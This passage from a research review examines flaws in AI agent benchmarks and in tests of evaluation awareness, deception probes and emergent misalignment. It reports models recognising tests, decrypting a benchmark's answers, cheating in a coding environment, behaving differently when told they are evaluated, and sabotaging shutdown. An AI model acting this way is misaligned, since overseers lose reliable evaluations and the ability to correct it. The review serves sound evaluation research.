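On τ-bench's no-change tasks, an untouched database is the correct outcome. Other graders give credit for empty submissions that are plainly wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, that asked for a summary of a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the grader still gave it full marks.

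The scoring code did not use the result of the validity check, and the agent had not tried to trick the grader. Shao and colleagues recommend that graders award no points until a submission passes the validity check. The team had picked out suspicious runs from this benchmark, so the case does not show how common the fault is.

A grader can also reward the form of a submission instead of its content. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The grader checked, for example, whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported, but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same score as the correct file.

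This benchmark had a second fault. The software around the language model automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. A script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for two leading models. When the team fixed only the grader, seven models still tied, because the software did the work for all of them. When the team also made the models do that work, they scored between 0 and 1 on one task. An empty submission would have revealed only the first fault. Finding the second required a script that did the work without a model.

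### Episodes without a grade

The structure of a benchmark can also lower a score. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found from HAL's records for the airline tasks that the grader had run in only 51% of the general-purpose agent's episodes (attempts at a task). HAL had stored the rest as failures. The grader had run in 98% of episodes for a second agent written specifically for τ-bench.

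The difference came from how the two agents ended a conversation. τ-bench grades an episode when the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal, and without it the grader did not run.

Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded them by τ-bench's own rule, without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, pooled over ten models. The specialised agent's accuracy barely changed on the nine of these models it had run with, and its 13-point lead over the general-purpose agent on those nine disappeared. HAL's developers confirmed the error and now describe the general-purpose agent's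 scores as a lower bound, but have not changed the archived scores.

Most of the improvement came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller gain cannot come from inaction, because the agent made the required change in each of the 23 newly passed episodes. The comparison between the two agents is fair because the same rule now applies to both, but 0.43 still includes some credit that an agent would get for doing nothing.

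The two studies together allow a rough estimate of what doing nothing would score on Liu's 41 tasks. Liu's set leaves out nine tasks whose reference solution neither reads nor changes the database. If an empty run passes all nine, then the other ten of the 19 tasks that Zhu and colleagues identified are among the 41, and doing nothing would score 10/41, or 0.24. The published accuracy of 0.30 would be only slightly above that score, while the corrected accuracy would be clearly above it. One of the ten models, DeepSeek R1, rose from 0.10 to 0.24 after the correction, the same score as doing nothing.

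Other faults cause failures that no agent could avoid. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Running a reference solution that ought to pass every task would reveal such a fault, but running a trivial agent would not, since it would fail the broken tasks anyway.

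### Corrupting a correct run

A trivial agent tests the grader on only one kind of wrong run. To test other kinds, a researcher can take a correct run, introduce a single error and check whether the grader rejects it. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on τ-bench. The grader gave 1 to a correct run, 0 to the same run with one wrong database change, and 0 to a run with a wrong answer. The grader can detect wrong work, yet an empty run still passes five retail tasks. The fault is in what those tasks require, and corrupting a run from a different task will not expose it.

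Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, corrupted runs on a larger scale. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the office software ServiceNow. Some runs left out a step or entered a wrong value, and some changed nothing yet reported success. The graders passed only nine of these, all WorkArena runs in which the omitted value was already correct by default. Abrich chose only tasks that require a change, so an empty run might still pass other tasks in the two benchmarks.

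The graders were much worse at catching errors when a run completed the task and also did something extra. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a dinner. A run that sent one coworker the same request twice still passed, because the grader checked that every expected request existed but did not count them. AppWorld's graders passed six such duplicates in all. Adding a count to the checks made them reject all six and still accept the correct runs. When WorkArena's grader ran once, after the agent submitted a form, it passed all 36 runs with an unrequested field filled in. Abrich wrote the errors by hand after reading the graders' code, so these results show that the graders can miss such errors but not how often agents make them.

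Some errors leave no trace in the final state. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on transactions with digital tokens, compared a grader that checks the final state with one that checks every step. The final-state grader caught only 6 of 285 corrupted runs in which assets left an account unintentionally. It also missed every run in which the agent acted before asking a necessary question. The step-by-step grader caught all of these.

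A stricter grader may also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports eight valid solutions to OSWorld tasks that the graders did not accept. A good test set for a grader therefore needs both corrupted runs and correct runs that take unusual routes. *NFTBench* tested three graders, including the two described above, on 366 legal alternatives, and all three accepted every one. As a related check during construction, *VerifierBench* (2026) deliberately weakens each task's grader and confirms that the task's test cases detect every change.

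### Keeping the grader apart

τ-bench's grader works out the expected final state by running the reference solution in the same simulated environment the agent used. The environment adds the solution's actions to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. Fifty-eight records contained the complete reference solution even though the agent had used no tools.

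This did not change the original scores, but it misleads anyone who later uses the records to study agents or train new ones. When Liu replayed a set of the records as stored, the result matched the recorded grade in 70% of cases. Removing the grader's actions first raised this to 92%. Running the reference solution in a separate copy of the environment, or labeling each action with who performed it, fixes the problem. Using a separate copy also makes it harder for agents to exploit a grader deliberately.

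### Which benchmarks report a floor

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the results of trivial agents. At least seven of the ten benchmarks the team assessed did not do this, including τ-bench, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. Some tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing.

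Practice in late 2026 is mixed. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, publishes a floor score for every task, set by a trivial agent that presses a random valid key on each trial. This agent goes through each task ten times, and the same code grades it and the real agents. *CogArena* also tightened, replaced or dropped four measures that random key presses had passed too easily.

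*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) builds the floor into the score. If a trivial answer scores b, a perfect one scores a and the agent scores s, the benchmark reports

(s − b) / (a − b),

so that a trivial answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Applied to HAL's airline results with a floor of 38%, a score of 54% becomes 0.26, and a score of 30% becomes −0.13. On τ-bench this would be too harsh on an agent that had checked the rules and refused for good reasons, because the formula treats its correct refusals like those of an empty run. Printing the floor beside the raw score avoids that problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach and records whether each run beats the trivial score by a set margin.

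Recent papers suggest that these are still exceptions. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) calls baselines without AI rare in agent benchmarks and adds a comparison with two people, who were allowed to use an AI assistant. Human scores help readers judge how hard a task is, but they do not show how many points an agent can get by doing nothing.

Audits need to report the actual score of an empty submission, because a pass or fail mark can hide tasks that an empty run passes. Zhang and colleagues include a row for this score in the summary card for each benchmark they audit, but they mark it only as pass or fail. τ-bench gets a pass because its grader does not reward form, even though the same paper reports five retail tasks that an empty run passes.

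Liu recommends that leaderboards also report the share of episodes that the grader scored. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate how long they will take, does this. Its graders scored 1,911 of 1,991 runs, and another 56 counted as zero because the agent had left nothing to grade. Only 24 runs had no score, so missing grades could hardly have changed the overall results. If the share of scored episodes had appeared beside HAL's 0.30, readers would have seen that half of the episodes had no grade.

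### When doing nothing is right

An agent should sometimes refuse to act, and a benchmark should reward it for doing so. An airline would not want an agent that changes every ticket on request. If τ-bench dropped its no-change tasks, an agent that never refused could get a perfect score. The tasks are worth keeping, but an unchanged database is weak evidence that the agent made the right decision.

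One solution is to score how an agent reached its answer separately from the answer itself. *GroundEval* (2026) does this for questions about company records, including some where the agent has to recognise that something is absent, which it cannot know without searching. On these questions, a model with no access to the records scored 0.487 for its answers and an agent that could search scored 0.359, so grading the answers alone would have ranked the model without access higher.

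For τ-bench, a grader could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why the ticket cannot be changed. But this requirement may reject a valid shortcut, such as skipping the lookup when the customer has already said which fare they bought and the rules for that fare determine the answer.

Pairing tasks avoids this problem. The benchmark would include each request twice, once with a ticket the agent may change and once with one it may not, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would fail every pair, and so would one that always makes the change. An agent that chose at random whether to make the change, but made every permitted change correctly when it did, would pass a quarter of the pairs. Balepur and Rudinger's paired multiple-choice questions work the same way.

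An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on a safety test that counts only harmful actions. The score therefore means little unless the test also measures whether the agent completes harmless tasks.

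## Tests for evaluation awareness, deception and emergent misalignment

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could score well on a safety test by behaving better than it normally would. Developers and governments use safety tests to predict how a model will behave with real users, and these predictions fail if the model's good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

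Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure also reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

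Evaluation awareness can also spoil tests of ability. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### When awareness changes behaviour

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activations to score records of its automated audits from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Of the records, 43% reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how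 much better or worse the model would behave outside an audit.

It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse in evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The models worked on long tasks and had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

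Differences in difficulty between the two settings could explain part of that gap, so the team also changed the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in a coding environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the drop may come from knowing the objective, as Hsu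 and Arnesen's results would suggest, rather than from knowing about the test.

A comparison with other added sentences would help, because models can react to any statement about their situation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because both statements reduced compliance by similar amounts, they may simply have made the models more careful. If only the grader statement had been tested, the drop would have looked like good behaviour put on for a grader.

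### Probes that respond to format

Experiments like these need a sentence that mentions the test, and a model's written reasoning shows only the awareness it states. Some researchers therefore look for unstated awareness by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats. They treat a probe's success as evidence that the model internally represents being tested.

But benchmark questions also look different from chats. Many have four lettered options or the fixed structure of a school word problem. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose with a 2×2 design, which combines two formats with two purposes to make four groups of prompts:

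- Benchmark format, evaluation: questions from MMLU, ARC and the mathematics test GSM8K.
- Free format, evaluation: the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- Free format, ordinary use: the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with an AI assistant.
- Benchmark format, ordinary use: ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

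Length was another possible shortcut, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 ranges and drew as many chat messages as benchmark questions in each range, which gave two groups of 1,076 prompts with similar lengths. The same method is used to match degree in link prediction.

The probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. A paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation from layer 24 activations.

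| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost perfect on its two training groups. Its average accuracy across all four groups, weighted equally, was (98.8 + 0 + 100 + 5.5)/4, or 51%, about the same as guessing. The other layers gave similar results.

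Two further checks support the explanation that the probe responds to format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone but kept their free format, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Some early rewrites had accidentally included a filled-in answer. The probe flagged 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the mistake had made the effect of format look smaller.

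### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to distinguish evaluation from ordinary use. However, each of the four groups comes from its own source and each source has only one label, so a probe could get every label right by recognising MuTual dialogues, ShareGPT messages, benchmark questions and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites, without any general notion of a test. A linear classifier can do this easily, since activations have thousands of dimensions and four well-separated groups can almost always be divided in any way. The 7.2% does not rule this out, because it comes from held-out prompts in the same four groups.

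The 100% score on the dialogues makes source recognition more plausible, because even a person would see little sign that the first line of an everyday conversation belongs to a test. These lines were also shorter than the chat messages, since the length matching covered only the standard probe's two training groups.

Prompts from new sources offer a partial check. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from two safety-testing collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A probe that detects testing in general might have flagged some, though many such requests look like ordinary messages from a malicious user. By contrast, an earlier study that Devbunova cites found that probes consistently flag safety benchmarks. Testing the paired probe on sources it wasn't trained on would be a more direct check.

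The standard probe's 94.5% is also open to interpretation. A question with four lettered options is more likely to come from a test than a casual message is, so format is legitimate evidence of a test, much as degree is legitimate evidence of a link. A model might use that evidence to decide how to behave. The result is a bigger problem for using the probe on realistic safety tests, which imitate ordinary use. Their format doesn't reveal that they are tests, and the standard probe missed every conversational test prompt.

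Devbunova tested only linear probes on one fairly small model, and describes some of the groups as proxies. Devbunova therefore does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

### Thirty-seven open models

Nayan and colleagues studied the question three months later with 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They first prompted each model to classify whether a chat transcript came from an evaluation. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

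The team then gave models Devbunova's four groups of prompts. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. Several of the models that had done well on transcripts correctly labelled over 90% of real benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten chat messages. They relied on format, as the standard probe had. The test itself may also have lowered the scores, since no model could be expected to recognise the opening line of a MuTual dialogue as part of an evaluation.

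Probes did better on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which includes 400 prompts that resemble either evaluation or deployment. Rewording the prompts lowered Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on activations from the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewording disrupts the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact. However, rewording a prompt doesn't change its subject, so a probe that tracked differences in subject would also have scored well. A simpler kind of probe, based on the difference between average activations, reached an AUROC of at most 0.86 on SAD.

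Steering is a stronger test than reading activations, because it changes them and measures the effect. The team added the direction that separates evaluation from deployment to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing the model towards "evaluation" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "deployment" lowered compliance by the same amount. Comparable random directions had no such effect, so this direction does influence safety behaviour. It is less certain what the direction represents, because one that partly represented format or fictional scenarios could produce the same change. The effect was also the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

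Finally, the team compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. A model's ability to spot evaluation transcripts did not predict its score on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or the strength of the signal a probe could find in the model (−0.11). The exception was that models better at spotting evaluations were less swayed by the framing of a harmful request (−0.79). This correlation held after the team adjusted for model size, though size is an imperfect measure of general capability, which correlates with many safety scores. A study that reports a single "awareness" score therefore needs to specify which of these measures it used.

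### Honest answers that set off deception probes

Deception probes have a similar problem. Developers hope to use them as monitors that flag when a model lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published probes that reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on deception outside their training data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence for research into human-like misbehaviour, tested what else triggers such probes.

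They took two of the published probes and gave them only honest material that resembles deception on the surface:

- Open falsehoods: the model is sarcastic, or plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only".
- Limited characters: the model speaks as a medieval peasant or as an alien who has just arrived on Earth.
- Repeated lies: the model recites a deceptive line like an actor in rehearsal, or translates or paraphrases one.

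Every example is honest, so any alarm is a false positive. Gupta and colleagues report that the false-positive rates were often high and conclude that the probes respond to surface cues and framing. In one example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth, so an alarm on that answer could not even be a reaction to a false statement.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still have this problem. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which 10 are deceptive and 500 are sarcasm or role-play. A probe ranks 200 of the sarcastic or role-play replies above all the deceptive ones, and ranks every other honest reply below them. Its AUROC is 9,790/9,990, or 0.98. But a threshold low enough to catch all 10 deceptive replies also produces 200 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of the alarms are real.

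If a probe is meant to detect known falsehoods, it should react to sarcasm, because a sarcastic model still produces a statement that it could recognise as false. Such a probe could be useful if a second check looked at the context. But it would not detect the intention to mislead, which is what people usually mean by deception.

The tests used to develop these probes also have faults. DeceptionBench is a set of scenarios for measuring deception. Its developers reported that its labels agreed with human judgement 97.1% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the true facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. They also looked up the nine safety benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues and found that four did not define what they measured and eight had no human baseline.

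### A truth probe with two possible targets

Another kind of probe is meant to recover the truth from a model's activations even when the model gives a false answer. Some studies found that such probes scored below chance on deceptive models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the way researchers train the probe can produce this result, so below-chance scores don't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide what it knows.

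The experiment is a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The model replies with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial so that a probe cannot succeed by tracking one letter.

Researchers often train truth probes on situations where they expect the model to be honest, here the ally trials. On those trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either one, and there is no way to tell which from its training data. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

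On rival trials the two are always opposite. Swapping the positives and negatives turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the same probe's two scores must add up to 1:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A score of 0.006 for the truth is therefore also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe still separates the trials almost perfectly, but it ranks them in reverse order, as the graph neural network GAT did when it learned the degree pattern backwards.

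Jayabahu's remedy resembles Devbunova's paired training. Jayabahu trained a second probe on ally and rival trials together, so the true bit no longer always matched the prescribed answer. The table shows both probes' AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, at the model's final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
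| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded but unsuccessful | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded but unsuccessful | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. That answer is false about half the time, so a deception rate near 50% can come from a model that has not learned to deceive. Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each value of the bit, which makes this pattern visible.

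The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including correctly labelled rival trials. The comparison therefore shows that the true bit was still recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two targets. The probe could not have succeeded by taking a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because the truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals.

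Retraining a probe for each condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instructions and trained a new probe on the ally trials of each. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some instructions caused the model to hide the truth. A single fixed probe, trained once on separate instructions, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were perfect on ally trials, so checking them only on honest answers would not have revealed the difference.

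The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be reading the model's copy of the input. In a version where the model had to work out the bit, none of the tested models deceived reliably. Jayabahu did not repeat the published studies and does not say that perfect aliasing explains their results. The below-chance scores in those studies could still come from models that hide the truth, but the scores alone are not evidence that the models do so.

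### Misalignment after harmless training

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many topics after training on a narrow task. For example, after developers fine-tune a model to write insecure code without warning the user, it gives malicious advice or claims that AI is superior to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers measure emergent misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model open questions, having another language model judge the answers, and calculating the percentage that are misaligned.

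Some of that percentage might appear after any unusual fine-tuning, because training on new material can erode what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues repeated two other researchers' experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of unusual scatological content. Among coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after the first and 4.52% after the second.

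The rate reported after harmful training has to exceed this baseline before anyone can attribute it to the harm in the data. A rate of 6% would barely exceed the baseline, while the baseline would leave most of a 40% rate unexplained. The comparison is only fair if both rates come from the same model, questions and judge. It also needs the model's rate before any fine-tuning, and preferably its rate after training on ordinary data, since both of these datasets were chosen for being strange.

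The choice of judge and cut-off can alone make a large difference to the measured rate of misalignment. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies that report 4% and 12% could therefore have observed identical behaviour. For example, if answers that score below 30 out of 100 count as misaligned, changing the rule to "30 or below" adds every answer that scored exactly 30, and there may be many of those if the judge tends to give round scores.

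This range comes from single scores drawn from the judge's output, while the 5.88% and 4.52% come from a method that uses the judge's probabilities, so placing the baseline inside the range would mix two scales. A difference of a few points between studies that used different judges means little anyway. Many judge prompts also contain leading phrases, such as saying that the answer might be harmful, which could raise the rates.

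Small question sets also add uncertainty. Many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10. Three questions that always get a bad answer can produce a rate of 6% in a set of 50, and one can produce 12.5% in a set of eight. Asking each question hundreds of times makes the rate for those questions more precise, but it does not show how the model would answer others.

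If the 5.88% in the benign baseline is real, a company could make its model misbehave by fine-tuning it on harmless data that express unpopular tastes. That would weaken the claim that harmful data cause the effect, but it would also make the practical problem larger.

### Matching claims to evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of claim they are making:

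- Behavioural: the model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions.
- Functional: the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use, such as misleading people.
- Causal-mechanistic: a particular factor, such as a training signal, a prompt or an internal feature, produces the behaviour.

Behavioural, functional and causal claims need different evidence. A rate from a careful benchmark is enough to support a behavioural claim. A functional claim about people usually needs tests with people, and a causal claim needs both an intervention and tests of other explanations. These claims don't have to be established in order, so a study can establish a narrow cause without first showing any wider harm.

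By this standard, AISI's 96% supports a behavioural claim about how often one model considered that it might be in a test. Even a high probe accuracy supports only a correlation. The steering experiment by Nayan and colleagues goes further because it changed a candidate cause and used random directions as a control. peralice's added sentence is also an intervention. Its effect supports the narrow claim that this sentence reduces cheating in this environment, but does not establish that Fable 5.2 behaves well in order to pass tests.

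The main objection to such controls is that they narrow the claims without showing that the phenomena are absent. Gupta and colleagues agree, and present their framework as a reason to read the findings more cautiously, not to dismiss them. For example, one team found that some models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism even when told to allow shutdown, which the team described as self-preservation. Others traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish a task. Their explanation removes much of the evidence for a wish to survive, but the models still interfered with their own shutdown.

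Most of these controls also used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Fable 5.2 responded to peralice's sentence in a way that Fable 5.1, a slightly older version, did not, so a negative result from a small model in early 2026 is weak evidence about the strongest models at the end of the year.

A more practical objection is that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous. Demands for more proof delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was clear, and a missed case of real deception could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside testing and incident reporting, but they want stronger evidence for claims about causes and intentions. A developer that finds 5% of answers misaligned after harmless fine-tuning should test its other fine-tuned models, whatever the cause.

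## Which network controls work for language models

Most controls from network biology have a usable counterpart for language models. Most evaluators can apply simple baselines, matching and tests of incremental value, because these need little more than the test items and the models' answers. Scrambling works on some prompts but rarely on training data. Outsiders often cannot tell which cases a model has never seen. Factual questions are the closest parallel to network biology, because how often a name appears in training text plays much the same role as a node's degree.

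### Frequent names and rare ones

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people did best on the rarest facts, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so their results show only that questions about rare facts are not harder to understand.

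A document that mentions both names is like a recorded link, and the number of documents that mention one of them is like a node's degree. When fewer than five documents mentioned both names, the counts for single names no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests that the models were mostly recalling facts from their training data rather than guessing based on how often each name appeared.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

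*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models still fail on rare facts even though scaling has improved average performance. The gap in recall between obscure and popular entities varies by model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 24.2% of the relevant facts for obscure entities and 38.7% for popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed between 5.9% and 8.1%.

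In biomedicine, a term's degree predicts how accurately language models handle it. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B could match terms in two standard vocabularies to their identifier codes. A term's annotation count, the number of proteins or diseases that a database links to it, predicted success. For terms with no such links, the models were right at most 0.4% of the time. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) likewise found much higher accuracy on heavily researched genes than on neglected ones. Part of that difference may arise because well-studied genes more often have names that hint at what they do.

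This shows that popularity makes questions easier, but that alone doesn't make it a shortcut. A model that has read a lot about Florence knows more about Florence. Popularity becomes a shortcut when right answers tend to be more famous than wrong ones, so that a program can score well by always choosing the most famous option. Degree was a shortcut of this kind in link prediction, because linked pairs had higher degrees than random negatives.

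### Famous wrong answers

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use fame in this way. It kept each question and its right answer but changed the three wrong options. In one version every wrong option was more famous than the right one, and in another all were less famous. A program that always chose the most famous option would score 0% on the first version and 100% on the second.

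Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% and 67.3% on the two versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%. These differences of about 9 points suggest that a small share of the answers depended on fame, though the famous and obscure options may also have differed in plausibility. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% and 44.9%, and Gemma-2-9B did slightly better against famous wrong options, perhaps because some were easy to rule out.

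Abdallah and colleagues put more weight on a correlation. When the wrong options were famous, the popularity of a model's choice had an average correlation of −0.86 with being right. The accuracies are better evidence, because the test's design partly produces this correlation. Every wrong option was more famous than the right one, so even random guessing would give a clearly negative figure.

How well known a gene is also affects how language models rank it. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave better ranks to disease genes with more submissions in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, and worse ranks to genes that came later in the prompt. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), Claude ranked possible cancer drug targets with the gene names either visible or hidden. Visible names changed the ranks systematically,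 which the study calls fame bias, but Claude recovered 11 approved targets across four cancers in both conditions. A model can therefore use a shortcut without scoring higher, although 11 targets are too few to rule out a modest gain.

### Counts that rival language models

Researchers have recently compared language models with baselines that only count. In one task, which resembles Kendiukhov's knockdown test, a model is given a treatment, such as a drug or the suppression of one gene, and predicts whether another gene's expression will change. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, built a baseline that scores each gene by how often it responded to other treatments. The baseline gives a gene the same score for every treatment, so its AUROC within any single gene is always 0.5.

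On one set of drug experiments, this baseline scored about 0.99 overall. GPT-5.4 mini, prompted to reason about biological mechanisms, scored 0.666 overall and 0.492 within genes. STATE, a specialised predictor that is not a language model, scored 0.992 overall and also 0.492 within genes. Its nearly perfect overall score is therefore not evidence that it could tell which drugs affect a given gene.

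*Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on gene knockdowns in four cell lines. The count-based baseline predicts each gene's most common answer in the training data. AROMA is a language model trained to reason about mechanisms, and SUMMER gives a language model the outcomes of 11 or 12 related experiments. The overall scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers and then averages the two results. The scores within genes are balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

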